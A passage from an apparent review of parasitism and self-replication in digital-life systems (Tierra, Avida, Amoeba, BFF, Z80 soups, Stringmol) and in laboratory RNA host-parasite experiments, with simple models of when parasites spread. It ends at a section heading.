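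The effect on hosts was usually negligible. Over the first 2,500 updates after the release, the number of host genotypes averaged 0.3% lower than in the controls, with changes ranging from a 32% loss to a 12% gain. Long-lasting invaders had a larger effect, reducing diversity in about nine cases out of ten. The average loss was only 4.1%, however, and only about 20 runs had long-lasting invaders.

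Strona and colleagues used further sets of paired runs to test whether two copies of a community could diverge by chance, and whether adding parasites, whatever their kind, might disturb a community.

| What the researchers released | Largest loss of host diversity | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4% | 6.1% |
| A parasite from the same period | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| A parasite from the past | 31.9% | 12.0% |

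The comparison suggests that the worst losses were related to the invaders' age, but it relies heavily on extreme cases, and a single unusual run can set the end of a range. The stronger evidence is that nearly a third of the long-lasting invasions caused losses larger than 95% of the changes seen in runs where nothing was released.

Invaders that performed many functions, or complex ones, tended to last longest. This fits the 2014 finding that parasites benefit from a broad range of functions, as expected from the infection rule. Invaders did worse in communities already crowded with parasites, and they also did worse the further they had travelled in time. Even with complete records of every organism, the best statistical model explained only 19% of the variation in how long invaders lasted and 12% of the variation in whether diversity rose or fell.

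Strona and colleagues argue that rare disasters still matter because glaciers release so many microbes. The reasoning is valid, but the percentages don't apply to real microbes. In Avida, a parasite can infect any host with which it shares one of nine functions. Every invader in the experiment had also already succeeded as a parasite, while many microbes in ice have never infected anything.

Strona and Lafferty's earlier experiment had examined the opposite change, the loss of hosts. In 100 evolved communities, parasites specialised mainly on hosts that were unlikely to die out. When the researchers removed hosts in the order they would normally have disappeared, nearly as many kinds of parasite survived as with the most favourable order possible. Removing hosts at random caused more parasite extinctions, especially in communities that had long been under stable conditions.

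### What the controls add and the rules take away

Only about a third of the populations with parasites evolved EQU in the 2014 experiment. A researcher who ran it only once would probably not have seen EQU evolve, and even if it had, could not have told whether the parasites were responsible. Ray's accounts of hyperparasites and cheaters have this second limitation, because they do not show what would have happened without the parasites that came before them. Using frozen and replayed parasites also makes it possible to separate the effect of parasites' presence from the effect of their ability to respond.

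Avida's rules make these comparisons possible by keeping hosts and parasites separate. Free-living organisms and parasites cannot evolve into each other. Hosts cannot capture a parasite's processor, and private memory prevents the kind of cheating that Ray found among Tierra's cooperators. Avida still produces surprises, such as organisms that "played dead" when an experimenter tested them, but the parasite experiments leave little room for new kinds of relationships between organisms.

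The memory effect also depends on the infection rule, which let parasites accumulate functions while hosts needed only one. Fortuna and colleagues note that Avida can use other infection rules taken from genetics. In one of these, the gene-for-gene model, hosts gain resistance genes and parasites gain the means to overcome them, which could make a straightforward arms race more likely. Because the 2014 study used a single rule, it shows that coevolution can increase complexity but doesn't establish that it generally does.

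Complexity also could not have increased indefinitely, because the experimenters' list ended with EQU. A host that evolved a more elaborate calculation would have gained nothing from it. Avida therefore does not show whether rivalry between organisms can keep producing novelty, the question that Tierra's long runs raised. Its hosts and parasites, like everything that evolved in Tierra, descended from self-copying programs that people had written.

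## Replicators that arise from random code

In the mid-1990s Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories built Amoeba, a system that resembled Tierra but started with random instructions instead of a self-copying program. *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a *New Scientist* report on the first version, whose memory had 1,000 slots. Of these, 700 held random strings of up to 25 instructions, drawn from a set of 16. Most strings did nothing useful when they ran, but some moved or copied pieces of code between slots, which occasionally produced a string that could copy itself.

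How often random code produces a replicator depends heavily on how many instructions the replicator needs. For a later version of Amoeba, Pargellis chose a set of 32 instructions with which a random sequence would need nine essential instructions to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. If each essential instruction must be one particular choice out of 32, needing two fewer makes a working sequence about 1,000 times more likely to arise by chance. The members could do without the other two because they shared instruction pointers with their neighbours, and so didn't need code to keep their own. Tierra's social hyperparasites also relied on neighbours of their own kind, but they descended from a program that Ray had written.

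Chance alone can also produce replicators in Avida's language. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) describes a search through 3 billion random sequences that found 170 replicators, or about one in 18 million. Most of them, but not all, could evolve further. The sequences did not interact with one another, so the search did not show whether replicators would arise sooner among random programs that do.

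### A soup of paired programs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes BFF, a system in which random programs rewrite each other. BFF uses an extended version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions.

The usual soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. A byte can have 256 values, and in BFF ten of these are instructions. Zero can end a loop, and the rest do nothing. In each epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the resulting 128 bytes as a single program, starting at the first byte. Each run stops after at most 8,192 steps, and the system then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. It never adds, removes or scores programs. Bytes change only when running code overwrites them or through random mutation, which occurs at a low rate.

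BFF has a read head and a write head, which mark the cells that a program is reading from and writing to. Five instructions are enough for a copying loop:

```
[   start of the loop
{   move the write head one cell left
.   copy the byte at the read head to the write head
>   move the read head one cell right
]   return to the start unless the read head is at a zero
```

Both heads start at the first cell. The write head's first step left wraps it around to the last cell of the joined pair. The loop copies the first byte there, the second byte to the cell before it, and so on, replacing the second program with a mirror image of the first. A reversed loop would not work, but the replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use as their example also has the loop's characters in reverse order at its other end, so its mirror image is the same program.

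To trace the origin of replicators, the researchers labelled each byte with when and where it had entered the soup. When a program copied a byte, it copied the label too. In one run, they traced the first replicator to a single program in epoch 2,355. It did not take over immediately. The researchers describe a period of "zero-poisoning", after which a different family of replicators filled the soup. Zeros may matter because the loop above stops when it reads one, so a program with a zero in the middle copies only its first part.

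Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. A working replicator can easily be lost before it spreads. A hand-written one placed in a random soup took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. A lone replicator is the second program in half of its pairings, and the first program's code may then destroy it.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran the soup without mutation, and replicators took over about as often as with it. They stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, and found only three takeovers. They concluded that most replicators arose through programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than by chance in the starting bytes or through mutation.

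### Competition after the takeover

Every BFF replicator reproduces by destroying its partner, which the 2024 paper compares to food. In this respect the replicator resembles a predator more than a parasite, because it uses the other program's space, not its code or processor time. The paper mentions parasites only when it describes Tierra.

The paper also reports competition among replicators. On a grid where programs could interact only with those within two cells, replicators spread in waves, which let different variants coexist. In a soup using another language, Forth, several variants were still competing after 20,000 steps. In experiments with machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor, early replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time and formed what the paper calls a sort of symbiotic ecosystem. Replicators that copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction usually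 displaced them. The researchers call their evidence on these later stages anecdotal, and they did not count how often one replicator relied on another.

BFF's rules allow one program to use another's code. Suppose the first program in a pair contains only bytes that do nothing. The instruction pointer passes through it and enters the second program. If the second program is a replicator that begins with the copying loop, the loop runs with both heads still at the start of the first program, so it copies the first program over most of the replicator.

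This would be parasitism much like Tierra's, but the parasite would have less to gain. Tierra's parasites benefited from being short, whereas every BFF program is 64 bytes long. An idle program would also be overwritten whenever it came second. The fixed length may help explain why the paper reports no parasites, although the researchers don't seem to have searched for them.

### Finding a replicator and spreading one

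The 2024 experiments detected replicators by compressing the soup. A soup full of copies compresses much more than a random one, so this method reveals a takeover but misses replicators that appear and die out. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) instead tested programs individually in *BFF*. The team included two of the original authors, Versari and Agüera y Arcas.

Their detector runs a program beside random bytes. It then takes whatever the program has written into the second half, runs that beside new random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats this process several times and checks whether the same bytes survive. The researchers allowed some bytes to differ because a replicator can work without copying every byte.

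The first replicator in BFF appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounted to testing 5 million programs. Knierim and colleagues then removed the interactions and produced programs by chance alone. In one set of experiments they generated every program from scratch, and in another they repeatedly mutated the same programs. They also varied how often each byte value occurred.

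| How often each byte value came up | Programs tested, all new | Programs tested, mutating 1 byte in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally often | 29 million | 200 million |
| As often as BFF wrote them shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 10 million |
| Instructions half the time | 450,000 | 2.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 | 520,000 |

The value 64 helps because, in the version of BFF used here, it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program's length apart. With that adjustment, random sampling needed about 1/53 as many programs as BFF. Knierim and colleagues calculated an advantage of about 25 times, but they compared 94,000 programs with 2.5 million interactions.

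Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, contrary to what the 2024 paper argued. It still did better than untuned random search, by a factor of about six against generating new programs and 40 against mutating 1 byte in 50. That mutation rate is near the upper end of the rate at which BFF itself changed bytes before a takeover. The faster searches also used knowledge of the language, because people decided that half the bytes should be instructions and that 64 would be useful.

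Before a takeover, however, interaction in BFF produces a mixture of bytes from which a random program is about 17 times more likely to be a replicator, as the second row of the table shows. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, had found a similar sequence in Amoeba. First some instructions became more common, then short pieces of code spread through memory, and finally some of these pieces combined into replicators.

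The new results also weaken a broader claim about BFF. Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), a summary of a talk by Agüera y Arcas, says that digital life evolves by small replicators merging into bigger ones, not by random mutation and selection as Darwinian theory usually presumes. One argument for this claim was that replicators failed to emerge when the system blocked mergers, which are copies that join bytes never previously copied together. Barricelli had given symbiosis a similar role in the 1950s.

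Knierim and colleagues limited how many earlier mergers a new merger could build on and how many sources it could combine. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly. Even with all copying blocked, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs eventually produced a replicator. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over. That is less surprising, because a new replicator's first copy of itself may well join bytes that have never been copied together, and the system cancels such copies. The experiments do not show how much mergers contribute to evolution after a takeover.

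### Copying and solving problems in one program

A program that has to copy itself has less room for anything else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied this tradeoff with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. They divided the programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to calculate, such as a sum of multiples of *x* and *x*².

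In each epoch, the system tests every program on three values of *x*. A program that gets all three right has a 100% chance of being selected for an interaction, minus a deduction for slow running, while one that fails has a 30% chance. The interaction works as in BFF. Correct answers give a program more opportunities to reproduce, but it still has to do the copying. Avida's rewards instead sped up the copying.

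The first replicators to spread consisted of a long chain of instructions that each copied two bytes. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for a calculation, so the number of solved problems fell as these replicators displaced programs that could calculate. Replicators using the Z80's block-copy instruction, LDIR, then took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for a calculation.

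LDIR replicators eventually took over even without an advantage for correct answers, because mutations broke them less often, but they took over faster when programs had problems to solve. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language, programs evolved a loop around a different instruction, which copies one byte at a time. That loop consistently took over when there were problems to solve, but without them it had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

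As a side effect of the deduction for slow running, many programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. A few behaved differently in the test and the interaction, using one of the processor's registers as a signal that nobody had intended. The register held *x* during a test, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16, and always held zero during an interaction. Programs that halted only when the register was nonzero saved time in the test and could still copy themselves afterwards.

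Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied the programs itself. This version solved more of the hard problems because programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and every copy was exact. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this variety did not help them solve more problems.

### When stealing stayed rare

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave random programs an explicit way to exploit each other. They used 16,384 Z80 programs of 32 bytes each and added an energy budget. Every program receives 24 units per epoch, can store up to 255, and spends one unit per instruction. When two programs meet, both run at once on separate processors, and the one with more energy runs more often. If one has 60 units and the other has 20, the first has a three-in-four chance of taking the next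 step.

An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but the thief receives only 80% of it and the rest disappears. The shortest replicator that the researchers wrote by hand has 11 bytes, so they assumed that copying costs about 11 units. If each thief takes 16 units, a program's gain or loss in one meeting is:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not steal | +13 | −3 |
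| Steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but if both steal, they end up with less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models, stealing is expected to win when partners meet at random and have no memory of past encounters.

In the soup, replicators evolved and stealing became rare, even when partners were random. Jha and colleagues call this cooperation, by which they mean only that programs did not steal. The successful programs still reproduced by overwriting their partners, so the experiment does not show that cooperation outcompeted overwriting. In one recorded interaction, a program that did not steal used its greater speed to stop a stealing program partway through and overwrite its code.

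The researchers' main explanation is that some stolen energy is lost, so a pair containing thieves may run out before either program finishes copying. In a test without mutation, thieves that took 32 units at a time did much worse than those that took 16. A larger set of runs fits this explanation less well, because thieves averaged 7.5% of the population when they took 24 units but 30% when they took 64, and changing the share of stolen energy they kept from 25% to 95% made no clear difference.

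A simpler model, in which each program either always steals or never does, showed that the timing of theft could matter. Energy determines which of two partners gets to replicate. If the choice depends on energy after the theft, thieves take over. If it depends on energy before the theft, the newly stolen energy doesn't help the thief replicate in that encounter. Programs that have avoided costly encounters between thieves have more energy stored, so non-thieves take over. Non-thieves also take over if replication comes before theft, because both partners are then of the same type. When the timing could evolve, non-thieves took over as long as mutual stealing did not increase total energy, and kept a substantial share of the population even when it did.

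Low stealing thus depended on several conditions. Jha and colleagues studied only theft that destroyed some energy. Energy determined how fast programs ran, and their method of replication could evolve. Random pairing was enough only when every program received the same energy. When some places on the grid supplied more energy than others, populations with random pairing collapsed into simple programs with little energy, while populations whose programs interacted only with neighbours did well.

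Stealing could also spread under different rules. In one variant, programs with more than 128 units of energy received no free energy, the partner with more energy always ran first, and programs could share energy as well as steal it. With thefts fixed at 16 units, stealing became common in one version of this set-up. In another version, which used a different rule for deducting energy when code ran, sharing became common instead.

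### What remained designed

Replicators arose in these soups without being designed, but only in suitable languages. In the Forth soup, one instruction could copy itself into the partner, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language in which their shortest hand-written replicator was 60 bytes long. No replicator appeared in billions of executions, and none appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator. When the researchers inserted a replicator, however, replicators often took over both soups.

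SUBLEQ can in principle carry out any computation, so general computing power does not make replicators likely to appear. It doesn't even guarantee that they are possible. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton that can perform any computation but proved that no pattern in it can replicate in a non-trivial sense. Its computing elements halt when they meet or enter each other's territory, so they cannot pass on information.

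The pairing rule gives every program a partner whose memory it can overwrite, always the same distance away, and sets the boundary between one individual and the next. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put BFF code on one long tape with no such boundaries, simple replicators without loops quickly took over if both heads started at the instruction pointer. Copying loops evolved only after the researchers moved one head's starting position further along the tape.

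The energy rule can determine what counts as exploitation. In some runs without stealing, Jha and colleagues deducted the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory the processor was using, even if the processor belonged to the other program. Programs then evolved whose processors moved into the partner's half and ran the copying from there, using the partner's energy. Like Tierra's parasites, these programs used a neighbour's code, but they arose without a hand-written ancestor. The copying also overwrote their own half, so it is less clear which of the two programs benefited. The researchers describe the arrangement as both mutualistic and exploitative, and it lasted almost only where programs interacted with their neighbours.

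Exploitation, in the broad sense of gaining at another program's expense, does not depend on a designed ancestor. Amoeba's colonies show that programs from random code can also come to need their neighbours, and the 2000 paper mentions viruses. Tierra's particular kind of parasite may depend more on the design of Ray's ancestor, which had a separate copy procedure that a mutant could drop to become shorter. BFF and the Z80 soups fix every program's length, which removes that advantage. None of the papers on these systems reports the immune hosts or hyperparasites that followed in Tierra.

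## Why parasites keep appearing: models and laboratory RNA

Parasites evolved in Barricelli's rows of numbers and in Tierra, but nobody has reported Tierra's kind of parasite in soups where every program has the same length. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that parasites are bound to arise among simple replicators and that evolving life can never permanently get rid of them. How far this holds depends partly on how much a replicator gains by losing its copying machinery.

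### When a parasite can spread

A small model gives a rough answer for Tierra. It is only an illustration and leaves out much of what happens in the soup. Suppose that hosts of length *L*<sub>h</sub> just replace themselves, leaving one surviving offspring each on average. Copying time is proportional to length, every program gets equal processor time, and parasites live as long as hosts. Each time a parasite of length *L*<sub>p</sub> tries to reproduce, it finds a usable host with probability *f*. While a host makes one copy, the parasite can make *L*<sub>h</sub> / *L*<sub>p</sub> attempts, so it spreads if

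*f* × *L*<sub>h</sub> / *L*<sub>p</sub> > 1

Tierra's ancestor had 80 instructions and its first parasite had 45, so the parasite increases only if *f* exceeds 45/80, or 0.5625. It can fail four times in ten and still increase, but it dies out if it fails half the time.

The value of *f* falls as parasites replace hosts. If an average of *n* usable hosts are scattered at random within reach, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−*n*</sup>. A search of 200 cells in each direction, with one host for every 160 cells, gives *n* = 2.5 and *f* = 0.92. Parasites then increase until hosts are about a third as common as before. At that point, parasites and hosts each only just replace themselves. *Tierra's missing neutrality* also describes an equilibrium at which hosts and parasites reproduce at equal rates.

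In the model, a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. In Tierra a failed call takes less time, which helps the parasite, but the failure can also move the parasite up the reaper's queue.

If processor time is proportional to length, the parasite's smaller share exactly cancels the time it saves. The condition becomes *f* > 1, which is impossible because *f* is a probability. For Ray's intermediate settings, which raised length to a power *p* between 0 and 1, the condition is *f* × (*L*<sub>h</sub> / *L*<sub>p</sub>)<sup>1−*p*</sup> > 1, so at *p* = 0.5 the parasite must succeed more than 75% of the time.

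This fits what Ray (1995) reports in *Macro-Evolution*. Small parasites proliferated when the settings favoured small organisms, and he does not mention parasites in his account of the long runs that favoured neither small nor large organisms, though he does not say they were absent. If they were absent, a shortage of hosts within reach is unlikely to be the reason, since the search limit in those runs was 10,000 cells. Ray did not publish a comparison in which only the slicer setting differed.

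### The argument that parasite-free states cannot last

Koonin and colleagues start with a replicator that carries instructions for a replicase, a molecule that copies replicators. The replicase has to recognise what to copy, so the replicator also carries a recognition signal. In known cases this signal is much shorter than the gene for a protein. A copying error can therefore delete part of the replicase gene and leave the signal intact. Replicases from other replicators will still copy the result, and faster because it is shorter.

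A replicator could prevent this if the recognition signal included the entire replicase gene, since any deletion would then also prevent the sequence from being copied. Koonin and colleagues argue that such a replicator would not last. Checking the whole sequence is a greater burden than checking part of it, and brings no benefit when there are no parasites. Mutants that check less would take over, and parasites could then arise. The same reasoning applies to any defence that eliminates parasites, because it is then a burden with no benefit.

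They also give a mathematical version, in which *R* is the number of replicators and *P* the number of parasites. With their symbols slightly simplified, and assuming that both decay at the same rate *d*, the equations are:

- rate of change of *R* = *R*²*F* / (1 + *αs*) − *dR*
- rate of change of *P* = *qPRF* / (1 + *s*) − *dP*

*F* is the share of resources still unused, and *q* is how many times faster the parasite copies. *s* is the strength of the defence, and *α* sets how much the defence slows the replicator's copying. Replication depends on *R*² because one replicator has to meet another to be copied.

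When parasites are rare, they can invade if *q* × (1 + *αs*) / (1 + *s*) > 1. This is the same condition as in the Tierra model, except that a defence, rather than a shortage of hosts, holds the parasite back. Without a defence, any parasite that copies faster than the host can invade. With Tierra's lengths, *q* is 1.78. If *α* is 0.1, a defence that slows the host by about 9% is enough to keep the parasite out. If *α* is 0.5, the defence needed slows the host to less than a quarter of its normal rate. If *α* is above 0.5625, no defence is strong enough.

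The equations also imply that a parasite able to invade will destroy the system. Hosts and parasites both need *R* and *F* to grow, so whatever slows one slows the other, and the parasites' share of the population keeps rising until too few hosts remain to copy anything. Tierra's hosts survived because they could copy themselves even when rare.

In a review published with the paper, Eric van Nimwegen, a biologist in Basel, agreed that parasite-free states are hard to stabilise but thought the paper came too close to presenting this as proved. He suggested that working recognition signals might be so isolated from one another that no small mutation leads from a strict one to a laxer one. He also thought a stable population might include some perfectly defended replicators, kept that way by parasites that exploit their less well defended mutants. Koonin and colleagues replied that they did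 not claim to cover every conceivable replicator, and that real recognition signals are simple and flexible enough to change gradually.

Van Nimwegen objected most strongly to the physics. Koonin and colleagues argue that a defence must always burden the replicator, because erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). Van Nimwegen answered that replicators use energy in everything they do, and that evolution has no general tendency to minimise this. He pointed out that the bacterium *E. coli* makes only about one error per thousand genome copies, so accuracy can't be much of a burden. Koonin and colleagues kept the physics but changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in the paper's title and elsewhere.

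The argument works without Landauer's principle as long as defences in practice reduce the fitness of the organisms that carry them, as they seem to in microbes. Koonin and colleagues cite evidence that microbes lose defence genes more often than genes with other functions. Defences can attack the organism's own genes and block useful genes arriving from other microbes. Parasites are extremely common, with 10 to 100 virus particles for every cell in most environments. However, some bacteria that live inside other organisms and have very small genomes seem to have no genetic parasites.

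### Stringmol: replicators that became slower

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied replicators that cannot copy themselves alone. Their system, Stringmol, is a simulated chemistry whose molecules are strings built from 33 symbols. Seven symbols carry out operations. The other 26 do nothing when they run, but they help determine which strings bind and can modify the operations. When two strings bind, they run as one program. The hand-written replicator copies its partner onto the partner's end, one symbol at a time, then cuts the copy off. Copying errors can change, insert or delete a symbol. Strings decay at random, and the system gives them no fitness score.

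A string is a parasite of a particular replicator if the replicator copies the string but the string does not copy the replicator. Here the host does the copying, as in the model of Koonin and colleagues, whereas in Tierra the parasite's own processor ran the host's code.

In early versions, where any string could meet any other, parasites soon drove everything extinct. For the 2021 study, the researchers put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each could bind only to strings in the eight surrounding cells. They ran the system 20 times, starting with 100 copies of a replicator 65 symbols long. Short parasites appeared almost immediately. Twelve runs went extinct, and the other eight were still going after two million time steps.

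Fast copying did not evolve, although it might seem to be the best strategy. In seven of the eight surviving runs, the strings became shorter at first but took about as long to copy as before. Later, both length and copying time increased in most runs. The researchers traced the reasons in detail in one run.

| Time step | How the most common replicator worked | Steps to copy its own kind |
|---|---|---|
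| 90,000 | Much like the original | 230 |
| 600,000 | Rewrote its own code, unchanged, before copying its partner | 183 |
| 680,000 | Passed control to its partner, and copied it only if the partner passed control back | 262 |
| 1,500,000 | Made two further checks on its partner | 224 |
| 2,000,000 | Had lost most of its checks | 157 |

When a replicator rewrites its own code, it delays the copying of a parasite by as many steps as the copying of another replicator. At 600,000 steps the replicator took 183 steps to copy its own kind and 129 to copy a parasite, a ratio of 1.42. If rewriting took 50 steps in each case, the ratio without it would have been about 1.7. The earlier parasite had a smaller advantage, 230 steps to 188, so the ratio rose as the strings became shorter, but rewriting kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Rewriting also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because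 the replicator used the same error-prone operation to rewrite itself as to copy others.

Passing control back and forth works more like a password check. A partner without the right code never reaches the copying loop, and while it is bound to the replicator, a less protected replicator can't copy it. Parasites soon got past this check because new parasites were nearly always mutants of the current replicators and inherited the right code. In Avida, by contrast, parasites gained new functions within their own long-lasting lineages.

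By 1.5 million steps, the replicators' checks had reduced parasitic reactions to 323 out of 5,671. To pass the checks, a parasite now had to keep so much code that it was hardly shorter than its host. Then the checks disappeared, replication became faster and parasites increased again. Koonin and colleagues had predicted this kind of decline, but one run cannot show how regularly it happens.

Hickinbotham and colleagues conclude that parasites drive the evolution of complex replicators. Their evidence is good for the run they traced, because they could follow each program step by step and see which strings it excluded. Unlike Zaman and colleagues in Avida, however, they had no comparison runs without parasites. Their evidence for common features, including rewriting and passing control, also comes only from populations that survived.

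*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) found both effects in a simpler model. Its digital organisms earn rewards by predicting their environment, and each has a parasite that takes more of the reward the more predictable the organism is. Even the simplest parasite greatly increased the average complexity of the survivors, but parasites could drive their hosts to extinction in harsh environments. The parasites did not reproduce or die, so this was not coevolution.

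### Parasites made of RNA

RNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with nucleotides and the virus's replicase, which copies the RNA. He then repeatedly let the replicase make copies and moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. Over time the RNA became shorter. It lost the virus's genes, which were useless in a test tube, but kept the parts that the replicase needed to recognise it. It ended up reproducing 15 times faster than the original, according to *Protein engineering*.

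Accounts differ on how short the RNA became, perhaps because they describe different experiments. *Viruses and Evolution* gives a reduction from 4,217 nucleotides to 218 over 74 transfers, and *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives one from 3,300 to 470. Either way, at least 85% of the RNA was dispensable. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that DNA in a different copying system also shrank over 100 rounds.

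These experiments confirm that the recognition signal can survive without the gene, and that shorter molecules then outcompete longer ones. But the short RNA had no host to harm, because Spiegelman supplied the replicase himself. In the Tierra model's terms, *f* stayed close to 1 however common the short molecules became.

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan made the RNA provide its own replicase. They used a host RNA of about 2,040 nucleotides that carries the gene for the main part of the Qβ replicase, and added *E. coli*'s machinery for making proteins from genes. They divided the mixture among about two billion water droplets in oil, each around two thousandths of a millimetre across. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) describes 120 rounds of this experiment. In each round, the researchers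 kept the droplets at 37°C for five hours, then replaced 80% of them with fresh droplets containing no RNA and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split.

The experiment started with one kind of host and no parasites. Within two rounds, the researchers detected a parasite of about 200 nucleotides that had lost the whole replicase gene. If copying time is proportional to length, the parasite was copied about nine times as fast as its host, so by the Tierra condition it needed to succeed in only about one attempt in nine.

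For about 35 rounds, the hosts and parasites rose and fell in fairly regular cycles. Hosts then evolved replicases that copied this parasite poorly, and after round 94 longer parasites appeared. The researchers tested pairs of hosts and parasites by mixing them in equal amounts for three hours.

| Host | Parasite | How many times the parasite multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | From round 13, about 220 nucleotides | About 200 |
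| From round 99 | From round 13 | Hardly at all |
| From round 99 | From round 99, about 1,070 nucleotides | About 20 |
| From round 115 | From round 99 | Less than 2 |
| From round 115 | From round 115, about 510 nucleotides | About 20 |

The longer parasites had kept part of a site that helps the replicase recognise its target. Furubayashi and colleagues think that hosts had evolved replicases that depended more on this site, so parasites without it could no longer spread. If so, the hosts had enlarged the recognition signal that parasites needed to keep. As in Stringmol, the new parasites came from recent hosts, but here the original short parasite's lineage also survived throughout the experiment.

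All of this came from one long run. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued it to 240 rounds and found that three lineages of hosts and two of parasites coexisted for roughly the last 50. They restarted the experiment twice from the mixture at round 76. Both repeats produced several coexisting lineages of hosts and parasites, with different mutations, which suggests that the diversity was not a fluke. Because the repeats share their first 76 rounds, they don't show how often parasites arise in the first place.

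By round 228, the difference between hosts and parasites was partly a matter of degree. One host's replicase copied all five kinds of RNA. The second host relied mainly on that replicase, though it carried a replicase gene of its own, and the third used both that replicase and its own. One parasite could use only the first host's replicase, while the other could use those of all three hosts.

### How waves and droplets protect hosts

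In the equations of Koonin and colleagues, every replicator can meet every other, so parasites that exhaust their hosts drive the whole population extinct. If replicators meet only their neighbours, the damage can stay local.

On Stringmol's grid, replicators spread into empty cells while parasites multiplied behind them. The parasites wiped out the replicators they reached, then died because nothing was left to copy them, which left empty space for other replicators. This cycle produced moving waves, which need time and space to form. Most of the runs that ended in extinction did so early, when fast parasites appeared before the waves had developed.

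Droplets also limit the damage because a parasite can use only the replicase in its own droplet, so hosts in droplets without parasites can multiply freely. If parasites are spread at random and there are five per droplet on average, fewer than 1% of droplets have none. After a fivefold dilution, the average is one per droplet and 37% have none. This helps explain the early cycles in the RNA experiment. As parasites became common, hosts replicated poorly in most droplets, and dilution removed both hosts and parasites faster than they multiplied. Parasites then became rare enough for hosts to recover.

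*Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* describes a mathematical model of temporary compartments. The model produced similar cycles when the number of molecules entering each compartment could vary. When that number was fixed, the critical level for the replicators' survival was about one molecule per compartment.

Experimental evidence also suggests that dilution matters. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* reports an experiment with two RNAs, one encoding the replicase and the other a metabolic enzyme. Most times that RNA became abundant, the researchers diluted the droplets 100-fold instead of fivefold. Both RNAs lasted for 79 rounds, and the researchers found parasites in only one of the five periods they checked. In a control experiment without the extra dilution,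 parasites appeared and multiplied excessively.

Compartments protect hosts even better if they grow and divide like cells. When such a compartment divides, chance gives some offspring fewer parasites than others, and those offspring grow faster. In the model from *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, parasites made up a quarter of all genes at the start and copied 50% faster than the rest, but they had almost vanished after about 16 generations. They disappeared under every combination of settings the researchers tried. This result challenges the claim that parasites always persist, although the test introduced them only at the start, whereas mutation keeps producing new ones in real replicators.

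Hyperparasites, which are parasites of parasites, may also help. In *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* (2025), Pirovino, Iseli and colleagues modelled early RNA and found that hyperparasites directed at a particular parasite could make the network resistant to it. In Tierra, hyperparasites drove parasites extinct.

### When to expect parasites

Parasites that have lost their own copying machinery are likely to appear when one replicator's machinery can copy another, it needs only a small part of the other's code to do so, and shorter replicators reproduce faster. Stringmol and the RNA droplets met all three conditions, as did Tierra when its settings favoured small organisms, and parasites appeared early in each.

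Removing any one of these conditions can prevent such parasites. Avida's private memory, for example, stops organisms from using each other's copying code. If replicators checked a partner's whole sequence, a parasite could not omit any part of it. Fixed lengths, as in BFF, and processor time proportional to length both remove the advantage of being short. Replicators can still exploit one another under these rules, for example by overwriting their partners or taking their energy.

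Spatial structure and compartments do more to stop parasites from destroying their hosts than to stop them from arising. By keeping both alive, they can allow hosts and parasites to coevolve for a long time.

It is therefore reasonable to expect parasites among replicators that meet the three conditions and have to evolve their own defences, but parasites are not inevitable among replicators in general. Evolved defences take resources to maintain and tend to decay once parasites become rare, whereas a rule built into a simulator uses none of the organisms' resources and mutation cannot remove it.

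## Whether evolved programs have strategies or purposes

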